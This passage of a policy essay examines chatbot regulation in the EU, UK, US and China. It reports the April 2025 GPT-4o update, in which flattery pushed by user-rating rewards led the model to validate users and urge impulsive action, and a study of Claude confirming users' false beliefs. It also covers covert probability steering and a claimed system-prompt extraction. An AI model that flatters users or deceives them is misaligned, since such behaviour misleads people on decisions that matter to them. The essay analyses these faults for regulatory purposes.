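Against this, people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan go without the Act's high-risk protections for another 16 months, although they keep their GDPR rights. For some of them it will be much longer. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that if a provider sells one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling further copies of the same type and model afterwards. A company that launches a hiring filter in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged to thousands of employers in the 2030s without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to launch by August 2026. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve the filter. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August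 2030 in any case.)

The delay also favoured companies that had waited over those that had prepared, which may encourage others to wait for another postponement. In November 2026 civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

Some delay was reasonable, but lawmakers postponed more than they needed to. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is scoring them, or to give a recruiter enough time to review its rejections. Lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date for these duties on deployers and postponed only the technical requirements. Some employers would have been unsure whether their software counted as high-risk, though there was little doubt about filters that rank applicants. Lawmakers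 could also have ended the exemption for older systems on a fixed date for everyone, as they did for public authorities.

### Disclosing how well supported an answer is

Article 50 ensures that the person with chest pain knows a machine is answering, but they already knew that when they opened the app. They would learn more from being told whether the answer came from a current medical guideline or whether the chatbot had found nothing to support it.

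Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare search engines with chatbots. A search engine returns a list of documents, and the user judges which to believe. A chatbot merges its sources into a single fluent answer, so the user no longer sees when the sources disagree or when one of them is poor. The paper calls the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces checking and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

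They go further and argue that language models don't track truth at all, and that giving a model access to documents makes it more convincing but not more knowledgeable. This seems too strong. A chatbot that finds the right guideline and quotes it accurately gives the user something to check, whatever happens inside the model. But one can reject their account of how models work and still accept that users need to know what an answer is based on.

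A law could therefore require providers to disclose how well supported an answer is. For a factual claim, the chatbot might link to the passage it relied on, and tell the user when it found no source or when good sources disagreed. It might also label answers by how likely they are to be right. Such labels are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of answers labeled "90% likely" are correct.

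The rule for when to check shows what a calibrated label could be worth. In the earlier example, 2% of answers are wrong, a £1 check catches half the errors, and checking a £20 purchase isn't worth the cost. Suppose the chatbot now marks 90% of its answers as well supported, of which 0.5% are wrong, and the other 10% as weakly supported, of which 15.5% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 2%, but a check on a weakly supported answer is worth 0.155 × 0.5 × £20, or £1.55. Over a hundred purchases, a buyer who checks only the ten weakly supported answers spends £10 and saves £15.50.

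The label makes checking worthwhile without making the chatbot more accurate. It also addresses the first gap in the rule, which is that users don't know how likely an answer is to be wrong.

Whether it would work in practice is uncertain. People may ignore the labels, as they ignore most privacy notices. A "well supported" label may also make them less likely to catch the remaining errors, since Palod and colleagues found that people accepted more answers, right and wrong, when shown an argument for them. A provider worried about lawsuits could mark almost everything as weakly supported, which would make the label useless. And a link can lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim, which is hard to notice without reading the document.

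Most of these problems call for testing. Before making labels compulsory, a regulator should run trials to check whether they lead people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It should penalise labels that are too cautious as well as those that are too confident. It can identify both by comparing the labels with how often the answers are right. Where experts disagree about the right answer, a chatbot could report the disagreement, but a percentage would be falsely precise.

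The Act already contains part of this idea. Providers of high-risk systems must state how accurate their systems are in the instructions for deployers, but a job applicant or a patient may never see those instructions. Providers of general-purpose chatbots outside the high-risk tier have no such duty. The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the main supervisor of chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, and gave it the power to demand access to them and explanations of how they work. The AI Office could use this access to check whether a chatbot's labels were accurate, but lawmakers would first have to require the labels.

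## Chatbots and personal finance in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, so people who ask chatbots about money depend on financial rules written for banks and advisers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces these rules but does not supervise general-purpose chatbots. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change personal finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), known as the Mills Review and published in July, found that people already consult chatbots about pensions, investments and debts. These are high-stakes decisions, and most people don't know that they would have no formal route to redress if a chatbot's advice was wrong.

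### Why chatbots fall outside the rules

The *regulatory perimeter* is the legal boundary between activities a regulator supervises and those it does not. In UK finance, the boundary depends on what a business does. A company needs the FCA's authorisation if, by way of business, it carries on a listed activity, such as advising on investments, for a listed type of product. Mills points out that this rule applies equally to banks, technology firms and dentists.

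Regulated advice is, broadly, a recommendation that a particular person buy, sell or keep a particular product, while anything less specific is guidance. Explaining how pensions work, for example, is not a regulated activity. Authorised firms can now also offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for a group of similar customers, such as people in their fifties who hold all their savings in cash.

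The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* says that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated because their providers did not set them up to help people with financial decisions. A tool built specifically to give financial advice probably would be regulated. The provider's intended use for the product matters more than the questions people ask it, as in the EU AI Act's test of intended purpose.

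Someone who gets bad advice from an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the adviser's firm to pay compensation. If the firm is insolvent, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. A saver who lost £20,000 of a £50,000 pension through unsuitable advice could hope to recover all of it. If a chatbot had given the same advice, neither body would help. The saver could still sue under general consumer law, but that is slow, expensive and uncertain.

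Users also lose the safeguards that apply before anything goes wrong. An authorised adviser must make sure that a recommendation suits the client, and a senior manager at the firm is personally accountable for how it runs its business. The firm also has a reason to be careful because it may have to pay compensation.

### What people believe about their protection

In April 2026, Yonder Consulting ran an online survey for Mills of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts. It used quotas to match the population on age, ethnicity, region, ability to use the internet and other traits. Eight focus groups in London and Leeds had helped shape the questions.

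The Review's summary reports that around 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. This slightly overstates the survey result, which was that 26% agreed that such tools provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Someone might agree because a chatbot once explained a savings account correctly, but still be unwilling to let it choose their pension. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed.

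Fewer people use AI for financial tasks than trust it. Of those who had done at least one financial task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% had used AI to help, mostly to explain, summarise or compare things. Use was higher for harder decisions. AI had helped 29% of people who had recently shopped for a pension, 34% of those who had shopped for investments and 45% of those who had sought debt advice. The last figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 2% of the sample, or roughly 100 people, so the true share could easily be 35% or 55%.

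Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice went wrong. The rest either believed they had some protection or didn't know.

The FCA found similar confusion in July 2026, when it surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of the respondents, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. But 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 86% understood that they should check its sources.

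People who expect compensation have less reason to check. On the earlier assumptions, a check on a £50,000 pension transfer was worth £500. A saver who believes a compensation scheme would refund any loss will think the check is worth almost nothing.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had first asked a chatbot, received wrong information and then needed help returning to a safer option, but Mills gives no count. In 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools. One question was about how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The allowance was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure. Newer models would probably do better, but nothing requires their providers to publish how often the models are wrong about UK finance.

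### When the alternative is no advice

Only 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice in a given year, according to FCA figures from 2024 that Mills cites. Abdi (2026) reported in *Millions turn to AI for financial advice despite FCA warnings* that more than three million people use AI for financial planning advice. Many of them would probably not have seen an adviser otherwise.

Cost is one reason people may not ask an adviser to check a chatbot's answer about their pension. Suppose an adviser charges £1,500 for a review, and a typical mistake loses a fifth of the money. On a £50,000 pension, the mistake costs £10,000, so the review is worth paying for only if the chatbot is wrong more than 15% of the time. On a £5,000 pension, the mistake costs £1,000, which is less than the adviser's fee, so the review isn't worth paying for however often the chatbot is wrong.

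Doing nothing also costs money. Mills cites an estimate that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Someone who keeps £10,000 in an account paying 1% when other accounts pay 4% gives up £300 a year. If a chatbot persuades them to move the money but mistakenly recommends an account paying 3% instead of 4%, they are still £200 a year better off.

The case for access is strongest for decisions like this one, where even mediocre advice is better than doing nothing and the saver can switch again next month. It is weaker for debts and pensions, where a bad decision can leave someone much worse off than doing nothing. Some people also have a better option than a chatbot. The Money and Pensions Service, a public body, offers free guidance through its MoneyHelper website and free pension appointments for people aged 50 and over.

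Chatbots may also not be reaching the people who most need help. In Mills's survey, people who used AI for their finances tended to be younger, better paid and more often employed than those who did not. People who saw no benefit in it were generally older and had lower incomes.

### From operator to observer

Mills describes five roles a person can play as AI takes over more of a task. To see how they differ, suppose a saver has £50,000 in her employer's pension plan, which charges 0.7% a year. Another provider charges 0.4%, so switching would save her £150 a year in fees. But her employer pays in £1,500 a year only while she stays in its plan, and the AI system doesn't take this into account.

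| Her role | What the AI system does | Her chance to catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Explains what the 0.7% charge means when she asks | Good: she is still doing the comparison herself |
| Collaborator | Draws up a comparison of pensions with her | Fair: she may notice that her employer's payments are missing |
| Consultant | Recommends switching, after asking when she wants to retire | Poor: she has to find a gap in a finished plan |
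| Approver | Fills in the transfer forms for her to authorise | One last look before she confirms |
| Observer | Moves the pension by itself, within limits she set earlier | None until afterwards, when she reads the activity log |

(The "consultant" here is the person, whom the system consults about her preferences.)

At the top of the table, the main danger is a wrong answer. Further down, it is harder to say what the user consented to and who is responsible. If she told an agent to "keep my pension charges low" and it did, she may struggle to show that anyone is at fault for a bad outcome.

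Giving AI more control over personal finances can still be sensible. Many people never look at their pension charges, and an agent that checks them every month could save money for savers who would never have managed their pensions themselves. In the survey, 36% said they would probably or definitely use AI that only made recommendations, 30% would use AI that asked permission before each action, and 20% would use AI that acted alone within set goals. Mills expects few parts of finance to become fully autonomous.

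Most of the Financial Conduct Authority's rules work well until the AI system starts to act. The regulatory perimeter, which separates regulated from unregulated activities, becomes harder to apply earlier, at the consultant stage, because a chatbot's personalised recommendation can look just like regulated advice.

### What Mills recommended and what the FCA has done

The first of Mills's seven recommendations was that the FCA consider reviewing the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and whether the rules on advice still fit. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing. The law firm A&O Shearman told its clients in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that the FCA "will" carry out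 this review, though Mills only recommended considering it.

The Designated Activities Regime offers a middle course between full regulation and none. It lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring the companies that do it to become authorised. For example, if the Treasury designated the answering of personal pension questions by widely used chatbots, the FCA could require accuracy tests and a warning about compensation. Mills also suggested that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers, including direct powers under consumer law.

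Another recommendation was a free AI service for financial guidance, run in the public interest and built on trusted sources. Mills worries that the best AI tools may require a subscription or serve the commercial interests of their operators. A public service would have no reason to steer people towards a product, and could refer someone with serious debts to a human adviser. The Money and Pensions Service could run it, with the FCA bringing the partners together, but nobody has yet decided who would pay for it.

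Such a service would offer information and guidance, so the saver who wants to know whether she should switch might get a careful list of things to consider, then ask ChatGPT anyway. Other people may never visit the service. Both problems would be smaller if it supplied its checked material to the chatbots people already use. A chatbot asked about workplace pensions would then give the warning about employers' payments. Mills suggests partnerships with outside providers, which could include this arrangement.

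The FCA has so far preferred persuasion. On 19 October 2026 its chief data officer, Rusu, called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*; reported in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quoted the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, as ruling out a push for new legislation. This fits the FCA's stated plan to rely on existing frameworks but is hard to reconcile with Mills's suggestion that it seek new powers.

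In November the FCA addressed AI agents, which can carry out transactions as well as discuss them. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, explains that companies must work out whether their agents do anything that needs authorisation, such as making payments or arranging credit, and that calling themselves technology providers will not exempt them. The FCA said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It also asked for safeguards to back up disclaimers. Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for the AI they use, and should decide whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent.

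These expectations mostly concern the approver and observer roles, and do much less for the consultant. A provider may need authorisation if its agent transfers the saver's pension. But if a chatbot recommends the same transfer and she fills in the forms herself, the FCA does not regard the recommendation as regulated advice, although she loses the same £1,500 a year.

### Are chatbots already giving regulated advice?

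In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett disputes that position and tests it by asking several widely available models for financial advice.

UK law defines investment advice more broadly for companies without authorisation than for those with it, which strengthens the legal case against the FCA's view. An authorised firm generally gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, but an unauthorised company can do so just by advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. A chatbot seems to do this when it tells a user, who may have uploaded their bank statements, to sell one named fund and buy another.

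The law exempts newspapers and news services whose main purpose is not to give investment advice, so a Sunday paper can recommend a share. The Financial Conduct Authority reasons similarly about general-purpose chatbots. Much of what chatbots tell people, such as a suggestion to hold more shares and less cash, is also too general to need authorisation, whoever gives it. But unlike a newspaper, which gives every reader the same tip, a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's age, debts and income. Such tailoring makes human advice valuable and makes people likely to follow it.

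The current situation is also unfair to regulated firms. They told Mills that the rules stop them from giving customers personalised support that an unregulated chatbot can offer. A bank that can see a customer's savings losing value to inflation has to be more careful about what it suggests than a chatbot that has only what the customer typed.

If a court agreed with the critics, chatbot providers would be breaking criminal law whenever they gave such advice in the course of business. Most would probably block questions about investments rather than apply for authorisation, and people with small pensions would lose the only tailored help they can afford. That risk is a good reason not to apply the full rules for advisers to chatbots, but it doesn't justify having no rules at all. Designating the activity would avoid both outcomes, but it would require legislation that the FCA says it won't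 seek.

### Do disclaimers change what people do?

Experiments suggest that a general disclaimer has little effect. In 2010 Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested the warning that US regulators require in advertisements for investment funds, which tells people that past performance does not guarantee future results. People who saw it were just as keen to invest in a fund with high past returns as people who saw no warning. A blunter version, which explained that high returns usually don't last, made people less keen. The FCA's tips for using AI include wording similar to the warning that had no effect.

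Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other measures to reduce overreliance on AI advice. They had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, then see a language model's advice and answer again. Some saw a note telling them to verify the advice, while others saw highlighting of uncertain passages or advice that left the final answer for them to infer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. People who become warier of all advice also reject correct answers, so savers could miss out on interest by ignoring correct advice to move their money out of an account paying 1%.

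Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from an AI search tool. When the tool began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. This supports the idea of labels that show how strong the evidence for an answer is.

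On this evidence, the FCA's disclaimers are unlikely to make people much better at spotting bad financial advice. 73% of young investors already know that AI can make mistakes, so a line saying so at the bottom of the screen would tell most of them nothing new. A disclaimer could do more good by correcting the belief that someone will compensate them. It might read, "If you lose money by following this answer, you cannot go to the Financial Ombudsman or claim compensation." It should appear when someone asks about moving a pension or taking on a debt, but not when they ask what an ISA is, because people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere.

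The FCA could test this cheaply by showing the sentence to half of a few hundred chatbot users. It should then ask both groups whether they have any protection, and see whether those who saw the sentence check more before a costly decision without also ignoring good advice.

Safeguards would probably help a saver with a workplace pension more than any disclaimer. For example, a chatbot could ask whether her employer pays into her current pension before comparing it with others. This would help her even if she trusted the chatbot and didn't know what it had missed.

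The FCA can ask providers to do this but cannot require it, because they are outside its regulatory perimeter. Without a requirement, they may drop disclaimers instead. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found that about 26% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, compared with about 1% in 2025. A provider that adds a prominent warning also risks losing users to one that doesn't, so consistent disclaimers probably require a rule that binds all providers.

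### Laws against posing as a professional

Some US states have begun by regulating claims about professional licences rather than the advice itself. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems and their advertising from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that the system holds a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is providing the care. The state boards that license doctors, nurses and other health professionals can enforce the law against companies that develop or deploy these systems.

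This kind of law is easy to justify, because a chatbot that calls itself a doctor gives patients a false reason to trust it, and banning the claim takes away no useful information. The ban is also easier to enforce than a rule on the quality of advice, because an investigator only has to show what the chatbot called itself.

However, a chatbot can say that it is not a doctor, recommend a dose, and still comply with AB 489. Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, for some note-taking, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Companies face fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban protects people from bad automated therapy, but it takes away a cheap option from those who can't get an appointment with a human therapist. A similar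 ban on financial advice in the UK would harm people with small pensions most.

UK law makes it an offence for a business to claim falsely that the Financial Conduct Authority has authorised it. That would cover a company that marketed its chatbot as an authorised financial adviser. The law does not address the more common mistake, in which users assume a chatbot is regulated although no one has told them so.

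## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: watching a chatbot's influence on its users

An accuracy test would catch a chatbot that misstates the ISA allowance, but not one that tells an anxious saver her risky plan is brilliant. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy. A small group of real users had tried the new version before its release and liked it, but the company withdrew the update within days.

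### What OpenAI changed

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

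OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures, called reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

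Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to open a candle shop. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. Nobody has to want a flattering chatbot for this to happen. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

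### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, let staff try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, discourages sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

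The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage. Thumbs ratings had helped to cause the problem, so they couldn't be relied on to reveal it.

People noticed this update quickly because its flattery was crude. A model that sided with users only slightly more often might have stayed in place for months. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people made a bad decision that weekend because of the update, and it would have been hard to produce one.

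OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor. These promises are sensible but voluntary, and OpenAI could drop them if a competitor were about to release a better model.

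### Measuring influence in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of how a chatbot affects its users' judgement comes from another provider, Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion. *Reality distortion* means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. *Value judgment distortion* means that the user hands over questions of right and wrong to the AI, such as whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable. *Action distortion* means that the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, for example by having the AI write every message to an estranged sister. The table combines the study's rating scale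 with rates from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Measure | What counts as severe | Severe cases | In 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | About 76,000 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

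Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But the last column shows how many would occur each day across 100 million conversations, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative daily figure for a large chatbot. One conversation can appear in more than one row. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations.

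The averages also depend on what people use the chatbot for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe cases were very rare. Such cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for personal advice could therefore have a higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way.

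Users most often came to false beliefs through Claude's sycophancy. Claude usually agreed with something the user already suspected, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", rather than inventing a falsehood. The users were seldom passive. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", accepted the answer and returned to ask for more.

### Counting cases without reading the chats

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, in which AI models read the conversations instead of researchers. A small model first discards clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rates the rest and briefly describes what happened in each. The software then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group without quoting anyone at length. The researchers can see how many people had Claude script their messages to a romantic interest without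 seeing who those people were.

The method can monitor very private conversations on a large scale, but its counts are rough. The main model's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up roughly half of the severe total. Some undercounting is also likely, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture rather than precise rates.

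The ratings also measure the potential for harm, not harm itself. If a woman has Claude write all her messages to a difficult ex-husband, that could count towards action distortion even if the messages say exactly what she means and spare her an argument. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is often fine. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who has great power over what a patient believes and does but normally uses it well.

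They looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. At those rates, 100 million conversations would include 48,000 of the first kind and 18,000 of the second. Actual harm may be more common, because many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot.

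Because the study examined conversations one at a time, it would also miss the saver who, over several months, comes to see caution as timidity. Each of her chats might look harmless. To detect the change, a provider would have to follow the same users over time, which is more intrusive.

### Why satisfied users are not enough

Competition may not solve this problem, because people may not abandon a chatbot that misleads them. In the same study, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three measures.

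Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's moral verdicts, or sent messages it wrote, and been harmed as a result. But users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still gave above-average ratings. Someone who regrets sending a message can switch to another chatbot, but someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them thinks the chatbot has helped them very well. A provider that competes for users' approval has little reason to lose that customer by having its chatbot disagree.

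This evidence is limited because people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues examined a *preference model*, software that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. On 360 invented prompts, picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of distorting answers. A carefully built reward signal may therefore not encourage the problem, though this one did little to reduce it.

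Reputation matters too. OpenAI reversed its update within days, and Anthropic published unflattering figures about its own product. Competition and bad publicity seem to work against faults that annoy people, but they work much less well against faults that people enjoy, so someone other than the user has to look for those.

### What providers could be made to disclose

The first option is to turn OpenAI's promise to announce its updates into a legal duty. Whenever a provider changed a widely used model, it would publish how the old and new versions scored on a standard set of tests. The notice might show that the old version agreed with a user's false claim in 6% of test conversations and the new one in 14%. Test results would be more useful than a description of the changes, because OpenAI's own staff thought the April update was too subtle to be worth announcing. Few users would read such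 notices, but journalists and regulators would. Updates matter to the public because, according to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), most people use one of a few models, so an update can shift many people's beliefs in the same direction at once. The regulator would need to change some of the tests regularly, or providers would train their models to pass them.

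Providers could also be required to publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec gave critics a standard to hold the company to, though it did not prevent the April update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted for it. Without a published standard, the company could have said that some people prefer a warmer chatbot.

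System prompts are easy to publish, and outsiders already try to extract them. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained ChatGPT's prompt from before and after the rollback and compared them to look for a possible cause. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt that Sunday as an emergency fix, so some of the differences may have been part of that fix. A dated public record of every version would settle such questions, but it would not reveal faults that come from training, which OpenAI said was mostly the source of this one.

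OpenAI's two statements amount to a fairly candid incident report. But the company chose what to include, and it left out any measurement of how sycophantic the model had been and how many people had used it. Compulsory reporting rules could require both, along with an explanation of why each check failed. The EU AI Act already makes providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents, but it defines these by outcomes such as death or serious harm to health or property, so a weekend of sycophantic responses would probably not qualify.

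Access to usage data would probably add the most, because only a provider can currently do what Sharma and colleagues did. They published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same analysis. A regulator could require the largest providers to do so on a million conversations every few months and publish the rates, which would show whether a new model had made things worse. An outside body could draw the sample and check the software's ratings on conversations that users had agreed to share. Outside researchers could also submit questions, and the provider's software would answer with counts, so that no chats would leave the company. These measures would make it routine for companies to analyse people's most private conversations, so the law should forbid them to use the results for advertising.

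### Steering an answer while the model writes it

A company can change what a chatbot says without retraining it or touching its system prompt. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how an operator could adjust those probabilities just before the pick:

*P′(w) ∝ P(w) × e^(λ × s(w))*

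Here *P(w)* is the model's own probability for the word *w*, *s(w)* is a score that is high for words the operator favours, *λ* sets the strength of the push, and *P′(w)* is the probability after the push.

Suppose a chatbot asked about pensions names provider A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. If the operator doubles A's weight, the weights become 80, 35 and 25, which add up to 140. The chatbot then names A 57% of the time, B 25% and C 18%. It still recommends all three, and each answer may be defensible. Camargo calls this "probability placement" when someone has paid for the change and nobody tells the user.

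The paper offers no evidence that any company does this, but the technique is practical. Some providers already adjust word probabilities to add an invisible watermark to AI-written text. And a company that sells advertising in its chatbot has an obvious motive.

Outsiders could detect a change like the one in the example. If a tester asked the same question 300 times before the change and 300 times after, a rise from 40% to 57% would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Finding the cause is harder. Camargo proves that for any steered system, an unsteered model could have learned exactly the same probabilities in training, so nobody who sees only the answers can tell the two apart. The difference matters legally, because an innocent quirk of training isn't a hidden advertisement. An investigator would need to see the software that runs the model and the company's contracts with advertisers.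 Steering aimed at particular people would also be harder to detect, because a tester's account might never trigger it.

A rule against undisclosed paid influence should therefore cover the whole product, whichever part produces the bias, and include a power to inspect it. Testing the model before release would not be enough, because the operator can start steering the day after.

### Laws on companion chatbots

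Some governments regulate emotional dependence as well as requiring disclosure. China has the broadest rules. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve such interaction.

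City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, sets out the duties. A provider may not cater to users so much that it makes them emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. It may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. It must also assess safety again when new technology significantly changes the service, which comes close to a duty to test updates like OpenAI's.

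US states have concentrated on children. At least eleven had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243, the first of the laws in the table below, mainly requires disclosure and a procedure for users in crisis, with breaks for minors (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that the newer laws also restrict design and attempts to maximise engagement.

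| Law | In force | Main protection against dependence | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Ban on inducing dependence, two-hour reminders, easy exit | Everyone |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Periodic breaks | Minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | No simulated romantic interest or emotional dependence | Minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | No manipulative techniques to keep users engaged, hourly reminders | Minors |
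| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Ban on 12 categories of unsafe features | Minors |

Under Washington's law, for example, a chatbot may not tell a teenager that their relationship depends on the teenager buying it a gift, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In New York, the attorney general can sue a developer, and the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

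Rules for minors work only if the provider knows who is a minor. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires operators to either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Adults therefore lose either some privacy or some freedom. New York also requires age checks, but LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer a method that doesn't need government identification and must delete the age data afterwards.

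*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) argues that US law leaves relationships with AI to individual choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and actively shapes the relationship. The study looked at China's draft and earlier US laws. The newer state laws have narrowed the difference for children, but it remains for adults.

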